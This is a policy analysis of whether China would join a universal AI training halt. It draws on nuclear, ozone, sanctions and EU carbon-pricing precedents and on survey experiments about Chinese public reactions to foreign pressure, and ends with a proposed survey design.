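The closest historical match to a universal AI safety rule is the 1963 test ban, and it is discouraging. The ban applied the same rule to every country, any country could join, and nobody threatened to punish those that stayed out. China denounced it and tested a bomb fifteen months later. Beijing was behind in nuclear weapons, and it judged the ban by what the leading nuclear powers would keep.

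In 1963, the countries asking China to stop already had nuclear weapons. No country has superintelligence today, so a halt would not leave its founders with something they denied to China. China's charge of monopoly would apply to their existing models and chips. China also lacked a seat at the United Nations in 1963 and had little to gain from joining a treaty. Today its labs are close behind the leaders, and a treaty could offer it chips.

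The 1996 ban is a more hopeful precedent, because China accepted a limit that would keep its arsenal inferior. But a country that wants only to deter attack can decide that it has enough warheads of a good enough design. It is less clear what "enough" would mean in AI, especially to a government that expects to overtake its rival. China also signed the 1996 ban 33 years after it denounced the first test ban. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, as some people fear, a change of mind that slow would come too late.

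China also tended to finish or protect something valuable just before it accepted a limit.

| Commitment | What China finished or protected |
|---|---|
| Accession to the NPT, March 1992 | Signed a contract for a power reactor in Pakistan ten weeks earlier |
| Test ban, September 1996 | Carried out its last announced test eight weeks earlier |
| Promise on Iran, October 1997 | Kept the right to complete two projects |
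| Missile promise, November 2000 | Went on honouring older contracts, to American objections |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, May 2004 | Signed a contract for a second reactor in Pakistan three weeks earlier |

None of this broke the rules as China understood them, and other governments also hurry to act before a limit takes effect. But for AI, the last few weeks before a halt could be the most dangerous. A lab that expected its country to join a halt in the spring would have a strong reason to start its largest training run in the winter, and if the treaty covered only later runs, the finished model would be legal.

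To avoid rewarding a rush to test, the NPT used a cutoff date in 1967, before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. A state that first tested that summer would not have counted as a nuclear power. A halt agreement could likewise count any model trained after a past date as a violation unless its owner gave it up. This would remove the reward for rushing, but it would also fix the ranking of countries as it stood on that date. Beijing accepted the 1967 cutoff because China had already tested a weapon by then and so counted as a nuclear power.

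## Other universal rules backed by penalties

In most of the nuclear and missile cases, Washington identified the danger and applied the pressure, so Beijing may have been reacting more to the United States than to the reasons it gave. Several other disputes help to distinguish between these explanations. In each, governments cited a danger that crossed borders and penalised countries that stayed out or disobeyed. The disputes differed in who authorised the penalty and what a country gained by joining.

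India was the target in one dispute, and China helped apply pressure in part of another. None of these rules would have stopped China from building something it thought decisive for its future power, so they are only partial precedents for a halt.

### India and the treaty that had no place for it

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff for counting as a nuclear power. It could therefore join only by giving up the bomb while China kept its own. The treaty set no penalty for staying out, but the main exporters imposed one through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they formed after India's test and which later refused to supply countries that kept any nuclear site closed to inspectors. When India tested again in May 1998, the United States and several allies added their own sanctions.

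Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He objected that five countries could keep nuclear weapons for their own security while telling India to do without, and called this "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He didn't deny that the weapons were dangerous, but he asked why they would make India dangerous if they made those five countries safer.

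Singh also pointed out that many countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and South Korea, had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. India had no such ally, so the same promise would have weakened its security more than Japan's. A halt agreement would have a similar problem if America's allies could use American models and China could not.

Two decisions in the 1990s strengthened the complaint. In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely, after an original term of 25 years. Singh thought this had made a temporary inequality permanent, and he wrote that India could otherwise have lived without openly building weapons. The next year's Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty could take effect only if 44 named countries ratified it, including India, which had already said it could not accede. Singh called this a "coercive clause" and said China had insisted on it. By his account, then,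 Beijing had used a universal rule to pressure a rival.

Security and the desire for status could also explain India's refusal. India lost a border war to China in 1962. China tested its first bomb two years later and went on to help Pakistan's nuclear programme. Singh himself wrote that national security was India's "lone touchstone". The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the 1998 tests to a consensus among Indian leaders that they needed the weapons, and to a public desire for international recognition. A critic in Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, argued that India had become militarily safer over the previous decade and that its talk of nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real reason for the tests. India might well have refused even a fairer treaty as long as China had the bomb.

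India's record on chemical weapons suggests that equal treatment did matter to it. The convention banning them has the same rules for every member, and India was an original party. It declared a stockpile when the convention took effect in 1997 and finished destroying it in 2009. But chemical weapons would have done little to deter China, so giving them up was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up nuclear weapons would have been.

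### An exception instead of membership

After the 1998 tests, India announced that it would carry out no more. Singh argued that India was therefore already meeting the test ban's basic obligation, although it had not signed. Anyone who looked only at whether India joined would have missed this restraint.

On September 6, 2008, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including China, agreed by consensus to make an exception for India, according to the *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The exception let them sell nuclear equipment and fuel to the part of India's civil programme that international inspectors monitored, while its military sites stayed closed to inspectors. In return, India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing, follow the group's export guidelines and work towards a treaty against producing more bomb material. Although India did not have to join the Non-Proliferation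 Treaty, the *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) presents the exception as part of an effort to secure the treaty's "widest possible implementation".

During the meeting, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated his country's commitment to "universal, non-discriminatory" disarmament in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008). When the meeting ended, Mukherjee (2008) welcomed the "clean waiver". But the waiver discriminated against Pakistan and Israel, which were also outside the treaty and got no exception. India had evidently objected to its own place in an unequal system more than to the inequality itself. WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, said that the waiver violated the treaty's rules and that Washington had used "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that opposed it.

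India's restraint helped its case, but the United States also wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. This is an awkward precedent for a coalition that wants Beijing to trust published conditions. India stayed outside the treaty, built the weapons the treaty was meant to prevent, and received much of what a member gets once it had become too important to exclude. If Chinese leaders expected the same treatment, they would have a reason to wait.

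### Sanctions that Beijing votes for

The UN Security Council can order every state to enforce sanctions, and China can veto these orders. Governments have often cited the same danger to justify both the Council's sanctions on Iran and North Korea and the extra sanctions the United States imposed alone. Comparing China's reactions to the two therefore shows how much the source of a penalty matters when the justification is much the same.

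China voted for the Council's first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, which passed 15 to 0, according to SIPRI's *UN Security Council voting record on Resolutions 1737, 1747, and 1929* (2016). It also voted for the fourth round on June 9, 2010. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), that resolution widened an arms embargo, restricted Iranian banks and shipping, and barred Iran from investing in uranium enrichment abroad. The Council promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment and inspectors confirmed it. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, asked all states to implement the resolution fully and stressed that the Council could suspend or even lift the sanctions if Iran complied.

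The next day China's foreign ministry cited the need to keep the nonproliferation regime effective, in *Remarks by Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Qin Gang* (2010). Three weeks later, however, when President Obama signed further American sanctions on Iran's fuel imports, Qin said that states should enforce the Council's resolution but that it "cannot be willfully elaborated on" to expand the sanctions, according to China Daily's *China against US unilateral sanctions on Iran* (2010).

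Beijing reacted in much the same way over North Korea. In June 2017 Washington proposed cutting off a Chinese bank, the Bank of Dandong, from the American financial system for helping to finance North Korea's weapons programme. A Chinese spokesman told the United States to "correct its error" and objected to long-arm jurisdiction, according to CGTN's *China opposes US sanctions outside UN framework*. That December, China voted with the rest of the UN Security Council to cap North Korea's imports of refined fuel and require other countries to send North Korean workers home. China's representative said the new sanctions reflected the international community's united position, according to *World demands DPRK denuclearization* (Zhao, 2017). Two months later Washington itself imposed sanctions on more shipping companies, some of them Chinese, and Beijing protested again. It said it had always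 fully enforced the UN's measures, the German broadcaster DW reported.

The fuel cap had a cost for China, which was North Korea's main supplier. Beijing was therefore willing to bear some of the burden of a nuclear rule when the Council had approved it. But the American measures also differed from the Council's by punishing Chinese companies directly, and any government might have objected to that.

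Beijing also had far more control over the Council's sanctions. *From UN to Unilateral Sanctions on Iran* (2010), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, argues that China could use its permanent seat to protect its interests in Iran while still following the rules. Brazil, which had less control, voted against the 2010 resolution and complained that the permanent members and Germany had negotiated it behind closed doors. China may therefore regard the Council as legitimate largely because it has a veto there.

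Having more countries impose the penalties does not solve the problem. When the European Union's 27 members sanctioned more Chinese companies over Russia in April 2026, China's commerce ministry objected in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the EU’s Inclusion of Chinese Companies* to "unilateral sanctions without the authorization of the UN Security Council". Members of a halt agreement that penalised China could expect the same objection.

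Beijing was not always consistent, even when a rule had the Council's authority. In the December 2017 resolution, the Council undertook to restrict North Korea's oil supply further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in 2022, but China and Russia vetoed the American draft resolution to tighten the limits. Relations with Washington had become much worse since 2017, though the danger and the forum were the same.

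### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal knew that a permanent member of the UN Security Council might use its veto to protect Iran, so they designed an automatic penalty called snapback. If a party to the deal complained that Iran had seriously broken it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would therefore let the sanctions return. China voted for the resolution that contained the mechanism.

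Britain, France and Germany used the snapback mechanism in August 2025, citing Iran's violations. China had already sent the UN Security Council a note blaming the United States and the three European countries for the trouble, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *China says there's no justification for JCPOA snapback activation*, 2025). On September 19, a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four votes, from China, Russia, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed with the same four votes (Iran International, *UN rejects Russian-Chinese push to delay Iran sanctions snapback*, 2025). The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

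China could not veto the return of UN sanctions on Iran, but it could make them harder to enforce. The Security Council was supposed to have a panel of experts to investigate violations. Its members had to agree on whom to appoint, and they went a year without doing so. On September 17, 2026, China and Russia vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

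China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, explained the veto to the General Assembly two weeks later. He called the snapback "legally and procedurally flawed" and blamed the crisis on America's withdrawal from the deal, its maximum pressure campaign and its use of force during talks. He also said the three European countries had failed to meet their own obligations. But he said Iran should still "fulfill its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons", according to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026).

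Sun therefore accepted the rule but rejected the penalty, arguing that the countries imposing it had broken their own commitments under the deal. That fits the view that Beijing cares more about assurance than justification. China also has other reasons to shield Iran, including its oil trade and its rivalry with Washington. Those interests already existed in 2010, when China still voted for sanctions, so they can't be the whole explanation. But the rivalry has grown since then, so the American withdrawal may have been a convenient argument as well as a sincere complaint.

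The drafters of a halt agreement would be tempted to include an automatic penalty, because a suspected cheat can block action against itself in a council that acts only by consensus. But the Iran case shows that a powerful member can lose the vote on whether a penalty applies and still disable the body that monitors the penalty.

### The ozone treaty's ban and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is much more encouraging for advocates of a path to membership. Its members agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, so a large country that stayed out could have undone the others' work.

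Members also agreed to restrict trade with non-parties. They had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them by January 1993, according to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). They later banned imports of goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They discouraged sales of technology for making CFCs, but exempted equipment for recycling them or developing alternatives. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics, but gave up the idea because the chemicals were too hard to detect.

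Members imposed these restrictions under a treaty they had written themselves, as members of a halt agreement would, without a Security Council resolution authorising them. The penalties also resemble a ban on selling AI chips to non-parties, since they covered the dangerous product and the means of making it but exempted some safer uses.

China and India attended the members' second meeting, in London in June 1990, as non-parties. By then, the ban on imports from them had been in force for six months. The head of the UN Environment Programme told the meeting that newly industrialising nations needed incentives to skip CFCs, and that without agreement on those incentives there could be "no meaningful Protocol" (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990). Two of the countries he had in mind, plainly China and India, had over a third of the world's people.

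The original treaty already gave developing countries that used few CFCs ten more years to comply. In London, richer members added a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. They set it at $160 million for the first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Developing countries got half the seats on the committee that ran it, and decisions needed a two-thirds majority in each half, so the donors could not outvote the recipients.

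India's delegate said the original text had contained "provisions which discriminated against developing countries", but that the new one met many of her government's concerns and she would recommend signing it. China's delegate said there had been useful progress and he would recommend ratification. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

China and India bargained over the terms of the ozone treaty and joined when the terms improved. India complained that the treaty was discriminatory, as it had about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the ozone treaty's members responded by giving latecomers easier terms than the countries that had caused most of the damage. Probably neither country would have joined a treaty that bound everyone identically.

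The penalty's contribution is harder to judge. Both the ban and the fund were in place when China joined, and the OECD found it hard to separate the effect of the trade measures from everything else. According to Brack, a specialist on trade and the environment, even the people who had negotiated the restrictions disagreed about their main purpose. Some thought it was to make countries join, while others thought it was to stop CFC factories from moving abroad. The evidence of danger had also become stronger, because scientists confirmed between 1987 and 1990 that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the negotiations that produced the fund and arrangements for sharing technology.

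Some developing countries still doubted the promises. In London, one non-party pointed out that the fund covered only three years and that access to technology was not assured. By 1992 developing members were complaining that many countries had not paid their contributions, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*. China stayed in despite these complaints. It later had a compliance problem of its own, when scientists traced a rise in emissions of one banned CFC after 2012 largely to eastern China. They found the rise by sampling the air, without sending anyone into a Chinese factory, but air sampling cannot detect a secret training run.

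China also gave up fairly little by joining. It used few CFCs per person, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. DuPont, the largest American producer, had said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years. China would lose far more from a halt. Nobody has a safe substitute for superintelligence to sell, although access to existing models might make up for some of that loss. Members would certainly have to offer more than an $80 million addition to a fund.

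### Europe's charge on Chinese airlines

In January 2012 the European Union brought aviation into its carbon market. Every airline that flew to or from a European airport would need permits for the carbon dioxide from the whole flight, including the part outside Europe. Airlines got most of their permits free. The fine was €100 for each tonne without a permit, and a government could ask for a ban on an airline that kept refusing to comply.

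This rule had several features that advocates of universal rules recommend. It was meant to limit climate change, bound European and Chinese airlines alike, and did not single out any country. The EU also offered to exempt incoming flights from countries that adopted equivalent measures. But the EU had acted without the agreement of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel.

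On February 6, China's aviation regulator barred Chinese airlines from joining the scheme, or raising fares because of it, without government approval. Airbus soon complained that Beijing was holding up approval for dozens of its long-range jets. China's airline association expected the scheme to cost its members about 800 million yuan (roughly $125 million) in the first year, a small sum compared with the aircraft orders. Beijing seems to have cared more about whether Europe could charge Chinese companies for what they did outside Europe than about the money. It also argued that developing countries should not carry the same climate burden as rich ones.

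The EU retreated in November, when it proposed to exempt flights between Europe and the rest of the world for a year while the UN agency worked on a global scheme. It has extended the exemption several times since. China was only partly responsible for the retreat. More than twenty governments had opposed the charge, including India, Russia and the United States, and Congress was passing a law to let American airlines refuse to pay.

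This case is strong evidence that a universal purpose and equal treatment are not enough to avoid backlash. Beijing retaliated even though the side imposing the rule had accepted it too and nobody could plausibly call the scheme an effort to contain China. The point extends beyond China, since Washington also rejected a universal rule that someone else had written and applied to American companies.

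Moving the dispute to the UN did not bring China in quickly either. In 2016 the UN's aviation agency agreed on a scheme for airlines to offset the growth in their emissions. China had said it expected to volunteer for the early phase, but then stayed out. China had rejected the European scheme by saying it preferred a UN solution, but that stated preference did not reliably predict whether it would join one.

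### A levy that China could keep at home

The EU tried again with a carbon border levy on goods. Companies that import products such as steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser must pay for the emissions from making them, at a price linked to what European producers pay. From October 2023, importers only had to report these emissions, and the charge began to apply to imports in January 2026. As with the aviation scheme, the EU authorised the penalty itself and cited climate change as the reason. Importers can deduct any carbon price the manufacturer has already paid at home.

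Beijing condemns the levy as a unilateral trade barrier and has objected to it at the World Trade Organization and at UN climate talks. But in March 2025 China added steel, cement and aluminium producers to its national carbon market, which until then had covered only power stations. All three industries are on the EU's list. The change raised the share of China's carbon dioxide emissions covered by the market from about 40% to about 60%.

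China had planned to add these industries long before the levy, for its own reasons, including a 2020 promise to reach carbon neutrality before 2060. The new industries also received their first permits free, so their exporters could deduct little from the levy at first. The levy may therefore have affected when the expansion happened, or which industries joined first, more than the decision to expand. Still, Beijing was moving in the direction Europe wanted while it denounced the levy.

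The difference from 2012 probably has a lot to do with who pays. Beijing could order its airlines not to hand over permits, and Europe would then have had to fine them or ban their planes. The border levy falls on European importers, whom Beijing can't command. If China charges its own steelmakers for carbon, it can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. The EU had the same reason for both measures, but only the levy made complying more attractive than refusing.

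### What changed Beijing's response

| Case | Penalty | Who authorised it | What joining or complying brought | What China or India said | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No nuclear imports, then sanctions after the 1998 tests | Exporting countries | Civil nuclear trade, but only without the bomb | Called the treaty discriminatory | India stayed out, tested, then accepted a special exception |
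| UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea | Limits on trade, arms and finance | Security Council, with China's vote | For Iran, suspension of the sanctions | Defended them as support for nonproliferation | China voted for them, but blocked new North Korean ones in 2022 |
| Extra American sanctions | Loss of access to American finance and trade | United States | No agreed route to relief for third countries' companies | Condemned unilateral sanctions | China protested |
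| UN sanctions on Iran after 2025 | Return of the earlier sanctions | Earlier Council resolution, without a new Chinese vote | Relief would need a new agreement | Called their return legally flawed | China rejected them and blocked monitoring |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade limits on non-parties | The treaty's members | More time, money and half the seats on the fund's committee | Asked for better terms | China and India joined |
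| EU aviation scheme | Fines and possible flight bans | European Union | Exemption for incoming flights from countries with equivalent measures | Rejected Europe's authority | China barred its airlines from joining |
| EU border levy | A charge on imports | European Union | Credit for a carbon price paid at home | Condemned it as a trade barrier | China expanded its carbon market |

The stated danger explains little of the variation in this table. Nuclear proliferation was the reason for both the Council's sanctions and Washington's extra ones, but China voted for the Council's and protested against Washington's. Climate change was the reason for both European measures, but China defied one and adapted to the other. The stated danger may have helped persuade China in the ozone case, where the scientific evidence became much stronger just before China agreed to join, but richer countries agreed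 to pay at the same time.

Applying the rules equally to the countries that enforced them also did less to win over Beijing than advocates of universal rules might hope. European airlines had to buy permits too, but Beijing still resisted. The ozone treaty bound rich countries more tightly than China, and Beijing joined. If a coalition offered China the same limits as its own members and nothing more, Beijing might want compensation for having started later. But China is much richer than it was in 1991 and competes with the United States at the frontier of AI, so other governments would be less willing to treat it as a poor latecomer.

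The cases also suggest a way for China to comply without appearing to surrender. Under the ozone treaty, a non-party could avoid the trade limits if members found that it followthe rules and had supplied data to prove it. The EU's border levy similarly credits a carbon price that China sets itself. Members of a halt agreement could lift their restrictions if China stopped dangerous training under its own law, whether or not it signed. They would still need proof, and Beijing would have to decide whether to admit inspectors from an agreement it had refused to join.

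## Experiments on who applies pressure and why

In the historical cases, the reason for a penalty, the countries behind it and the terms for ending it tended to change together. Survey experiments can change them one at a time. Researchers show randomly assigned groups the same news with one detail altered, so any difference between the groups' answers comes from that detail or from chance. The most relevant experiments provide a good deal of evidence about the effect of who is behind a penalty, but much less about the effect of the reason for it, on which the proposition depends.

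### The same words from different senders

For *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users in February 2016. One group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. Another group read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman, and a third read nothing. Compared with those who read nothing, people who read the American version were 6.6 percentage points less likely to say that women's rights in China were not good enough, and 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

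In *Hostile Forces*, a later book, Gruffydd-Jones (2022) describes a more realistic test of 1,211 people in early 2018. Some read a news story about the closure of a women's rights centre, and others read the same story presented as an American demand to reopen it. The American demand made people 9.5 points less likely to "like" a social media post supporting the centre and 12.4 points less likely to choose a women's group to receive a donation. Those who read about the demand gave more to a group defending China's claims in the South China Sea, which may mean they saw the story as being about rivalry with Washington.

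Most of these people did not dislike America. In both experiments the backlash was stronger among those who thought well of the United States as a country, and among those who distrusted its China policy. It was also stronger among patriotic respondents, many of them liberal and well educated, who might otherwise have supported the cause. This is discouraging for a coalition that hopes to win over China's worried scientists, though the experiments surveyed the online public rather than scientists.

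Interviews with 170 people in an eastern Chinese city help explain the results. Gruffydd-Jones and his assistants found that people agreed with criticism of women's rights far more often when it came from the United Nations or the African Union than from the United States. Only three thought the UN was acting for Washington. Many called the African Union hypocritical, but they didn't defend China's record as they did when the criticism was American. Gruffydd-Jones concludes that perceived hostility causes the backlash, and that hypocrisy matters less. If he is right, a coalition that stopped its own AI labs would gain little from consistency alone. It would have to convince people that stopping showed it did not intend to harm China.

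Some interviewees asked for something close to a universal rule. An academic discussing the ivory trade said he could accept criticism if every country faced up to its own ivory problem and they worked on it together. But nobody had asked him to give up anything he valued, and people who object to being singled out may object for a different reason once a rule covers everyone.

Russian opinion depended less on who imposed the sanctions. *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye 2017) reports a national survey of 2,000 Russians in November 2016. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support for the Russian leadership was 3.52 among people who received no reminder of sanctions, 3.40 among those reminded of American sanctions and 3.46 among those reminded of European ones. These differences could all be due to chance. However, both sets of sanctions were Western, and most respondents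 presumably knew about them already, so the reminders may have given them no new information.

### What Chinese newspapers pass on

A coalition that chooses who applies pressure and how it is worded still can't control which messages reach the Chinese public. Gruffydd-Jones collected 1,337 instances of foreign pressure over human rights in China between 1979 and 2011 and checked which ones *People's Daily* had reported. The newspaper reported 228, often including the details of the criticism. American pressure was more than twice as likely to be reported as pressure from other Western sources, and over ten times as likely as pressure from non-Western countries.

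The newspaper also reported far more American pressure in the four weeks after a clash between Washington and Beijing, while its coverage of other countries' pressure did not change. It printed general accusations much more often than new information about particular abuses, which it almost never reported. When Turkish ministers accused Beijing of "genocide" in 2009, Chinese state media did not report the accusation.

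If state media treated AI the same way, Chinese readers would hear a lot about an angry speech in Washington and very little about a technical report from a neutral inspectorate. *Global Times* had already left out Amodei's offer to admit outside evaluators.

Publicity also changes who reacts to foreign criticism. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) reports a June 2021 experiment in which 1,163 Chinese internet users chose which of three articles they would like to read and were then randomly assigned one. Among people who had not chosen the article about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8. It had almost no effect on those who had chosen it. The people who react badly to foreign criticism are therefore mostly people who wouldn't have looked for it, and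 they will see it mainly when the government publicizes it prominently.

### Changing the reason

The COVID article also provided one of the few tests in which the stated harm was global. The US secretary of state was shown blaming China for concealing the outbreak and letting the virus spread around the world, and the accusation evidently provoked a backlash even though the danger was to everyone. But the accusation concerned past conduct and included no request for future restraint, and no group read the same accusation with a different reason given for it.

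Unexpectedly, the reluctant readers also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into their government's early handling of the virus, including one by the United Nations, even as they became more satisfied with that government. Perhaps they expected an inquiry to clear China's name. The result is mildly encouraging for a treaty that depends on inspectors, because greater pride in the country didn't make these readers less willing to see it investigated.

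In the 2016 interviews, criticism of China's air pollution drew the friendliest responses. Gruffydd-Jones showed 40 people criticism of the air in Chinese cities, attributed either to the United States or to the UN's environment agency. Most called it justified, whichever source they were given. One man reasoned that China's environment might affect the United States, "so of course they want to help". He saw American self-interest as a sign of sincerity, and advocates of universal rules hope Beijing will see a warning about AI the same way.

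These interviewees already believed in the danger because they could see the smog. The interviews therefore support a narrower claim than the proposition, namely that people accept a rival's warning about a shared danger when they already fear it. China's record on nuclear exports to Iran also fits this narrower claim. But forty interviews are little evidence even for that, and the interviewees were judging criticism, not a penalty.

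Frye comes closest to varying only the reason for a real penalty. In January 2017 he surveyed another 1,600 Russians. Support for the leadership averaged 3.59 among those who heard nothing about sanctions and 3.71 among those reminded of American sanctions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It averaged 3.95 among those also reminded that Washington imposed the sanctions because Russia annexed Crimea. The published version, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, likewise concludes that Russians reacted more strongly to the reason for the sanctions than to the sanctions themselves.

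So the reason can matter a great deal, but here giving it made the target's government more popular. The annexation was popular in Russia, and naming it reminded people of something they were proud of. A coalition that penalised China for training powerful AI might also make Beijing more popular if Chinese citizens regarded their country's models as a national achievement. It would probably do better to name the particular kind of training it feared than to complain about Chinese AI in general. Frye's experiment can't show whether a safety reason would work better than a security one, because both of his versions left Washington's motive unstated.

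Frye also found some evidence that the prospect of relief matters. Reminding Russians of the sanctions lowered their opinion of the United States. But a group told that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions rated the United States 0.31 points higher, on average, than people told nothing. This message mentioned Trump as well as relief, and Russia would not have had to do anything to earn that relief, so the experiment did not test a path to membership.

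Changing whom the criticism blamed also had a large effect. When Gruffydd-Jones added that the Chinese government, not the Chinese people, was at fault, the backlash against the American version disappeared. Since the sender and the subject stayed the same, this result suggests that an American demand doesn't have to offend the public if people don't take it as an attack on the nation. A coalition could hardly use this wording, though, because it needs the agreement of the leaders it would be blaming.

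### Technology and trade restrictions

Unlike criticism, a chip ban directly harms its target. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three experiments in China between 2019 and 2021 in which they reminded some people of American trade restrictions. The reminders reduced support for free trade, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. An experiment in Argentina, run after Washington raised tariffs on Argentine goods, also gave this result, which suggests that a country doesn't have to be America's rival to react this way.

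Most of the fall in support for trade reflected less enthusiasm for trade with any country, rather than a wish to retaliate against the United States. A coalition that excluded the United States might therefore still meet resentment that Washington had caused. Steinberg and Tan suspected that a restriction would provoke more anger if it targeted one country rather than many, or if one country imposed it rather than an international body. Both ideas would strengthen the case for universal rules, but Steinberg and Tan left them for others to test.

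In another randomised experiment, *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, researchers reminded Chinese internet users of either AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies. This is a small sign that technology pressure can make citizens want to help their own industry. One of the reminders was only about AI competition, so a coalition would have to avoid sounding like a competitor.

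The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports the most recent polling on the chip controls. Between October 2025 and January 2026, pollsters asked 2,506 Chinese adults how China should respond to the controls. Forty per cent preferred restricting rare earth exports, 35% preferred investing more in Chinese chipmaking, 21% wanted to get around the controls through third countries, and only 4% chose negotiation. But 57% of the same people expected China and the United States to reach a balanced trade agreement eventually. The pollsters also described the controls with no offer attached, so the poll does not show how many people would negotiate over a ban with published conditions for ending it.

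### From citizens to leaders

Chinese citizens will not decide whether China joins a halt agreement, so their opinions matter here only if leaders fear or share them. Gueorguiev notes in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that many people doubt public opinion has much influence on Chinese policy, and that restrictions on polling make the public hard to study.

Two sets of experiments suggest that Chinese leaders risk public disapproval when they back down. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) gave Chinese citizens scenarios about territorial disputes and found that they disapproved more of inaction when their government had first explicitly threatened to use force. Li and Chen (2018) found in experiments on 5,375 Chinese adults that empty threats and broken commitments brought substantial disapproval because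 people worried about China's reputation abroad.

But Weiss and Dafoe found that people also approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Judging by their results, the foreign ministry's promise of "necessary measures" after the November chip rule would have done it little harm at home even if no measures followed. Beijing could denounce a coalition loudly and still negotiate with it, as long as its threats were too vague for people to notice when it dropped them.

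Citizens also approved more of restraint when the government linked it to future success or to China's past mistreatment by foreigners. Chinese leaders could therefore probably justify a concession to the public. But the most effective argument, that stopping now would make China stronger in the future, would lead the other members of a halt to wonder what Beijing planned to do then.

Leaders can also keep foreign pressure out of public view. In March 2015 Chinese police arrested five feminist activists, and Western governments and the UN pressed for their release. State media said almost nothing, and the women were out on bail in just over a month. Gruffydd-Jones examined 1,199 released political prisoners and found that those whose arrests *People's Daily* had covered were about half as likely to have been freed on bail without a trial. He doesn't treat this as a rigorous test, and the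 most sensitive prisoners would get more coverage and harsher treatment anyway. Still, the result is consistent with a government that stirs up the public after deciding to resist. In 2018 the commerce ministry asked citizens how to answer American tariffs, and leaders then cited public opinion to justify retaliation, according to Steinberg and Tan.

If public anger mostly follows the leaders' decision, experiments on ordinary citizens measure how hard it would be for leaders to explain a concession, more than how likely they are to make one. The leaders' advisers may be harder to win over than the public. In a separate analysis of five surveys, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes to security policy were more hawkish than dovish overall, and that elites and internet users were more hawkish still.

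### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compared a security reason with a safety reason for denying China the same chips. A suitable experiment would tell every respondent that China was about to lose access to the same AI chips on the same date, with the same companies affected, and would vary four other features independently.

| Feature | Version resembling current controls | Version resembling a universal rule |
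|---|---|---|
| Reason | The chips could strengthen China's military | AI that escapes human control could kill people everywhere |
| Sender | The United States alone | Thirty countries, including the United States and several developing countries |
| Reciprocity | American companies continue training | Inspectors have confirmed that American companies stopped |
| Path to membership | No conditions for ending the ban | The ban ends once inspectors confirm that China has stopped the same training |

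This gives sixteen combinations. Comparing the version with all four current features to the version with all four universal ones would test the whole package. The eight pairs that differ only in the reason given would test the effect of that reason alone. If people reacted alike within those pairs but differently when American companies stopped, the terms would explain their reactions better than the reason did.

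Every version would need to mention all four features. Respondents who read only that the ban was about catastrophic risk might assume that American labs had stopped too, and researchers would then mistake the effect of reciprocity for the effect of the stated reason. Researchers could ask respondents whether China should retaliate even if doing so would harm China, spend more on its own chips, or open talks on joining. They should ask last whether the ban was really meant to hold China back, since asking earlier would suggest the idea to respondents.

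The sample would have to be large. If about half of respondents favoured retaliation and the safety reason lowered that by 5 points, researchers would need roughly 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect whether the reason lowered support by 5 points more when American labs had stopped, they would need about 12,500. With 1,200 people, the size of Gruffydd-Jones's first survey, they could reliably detect the reason's overall effect only if it were about 8 points or more.

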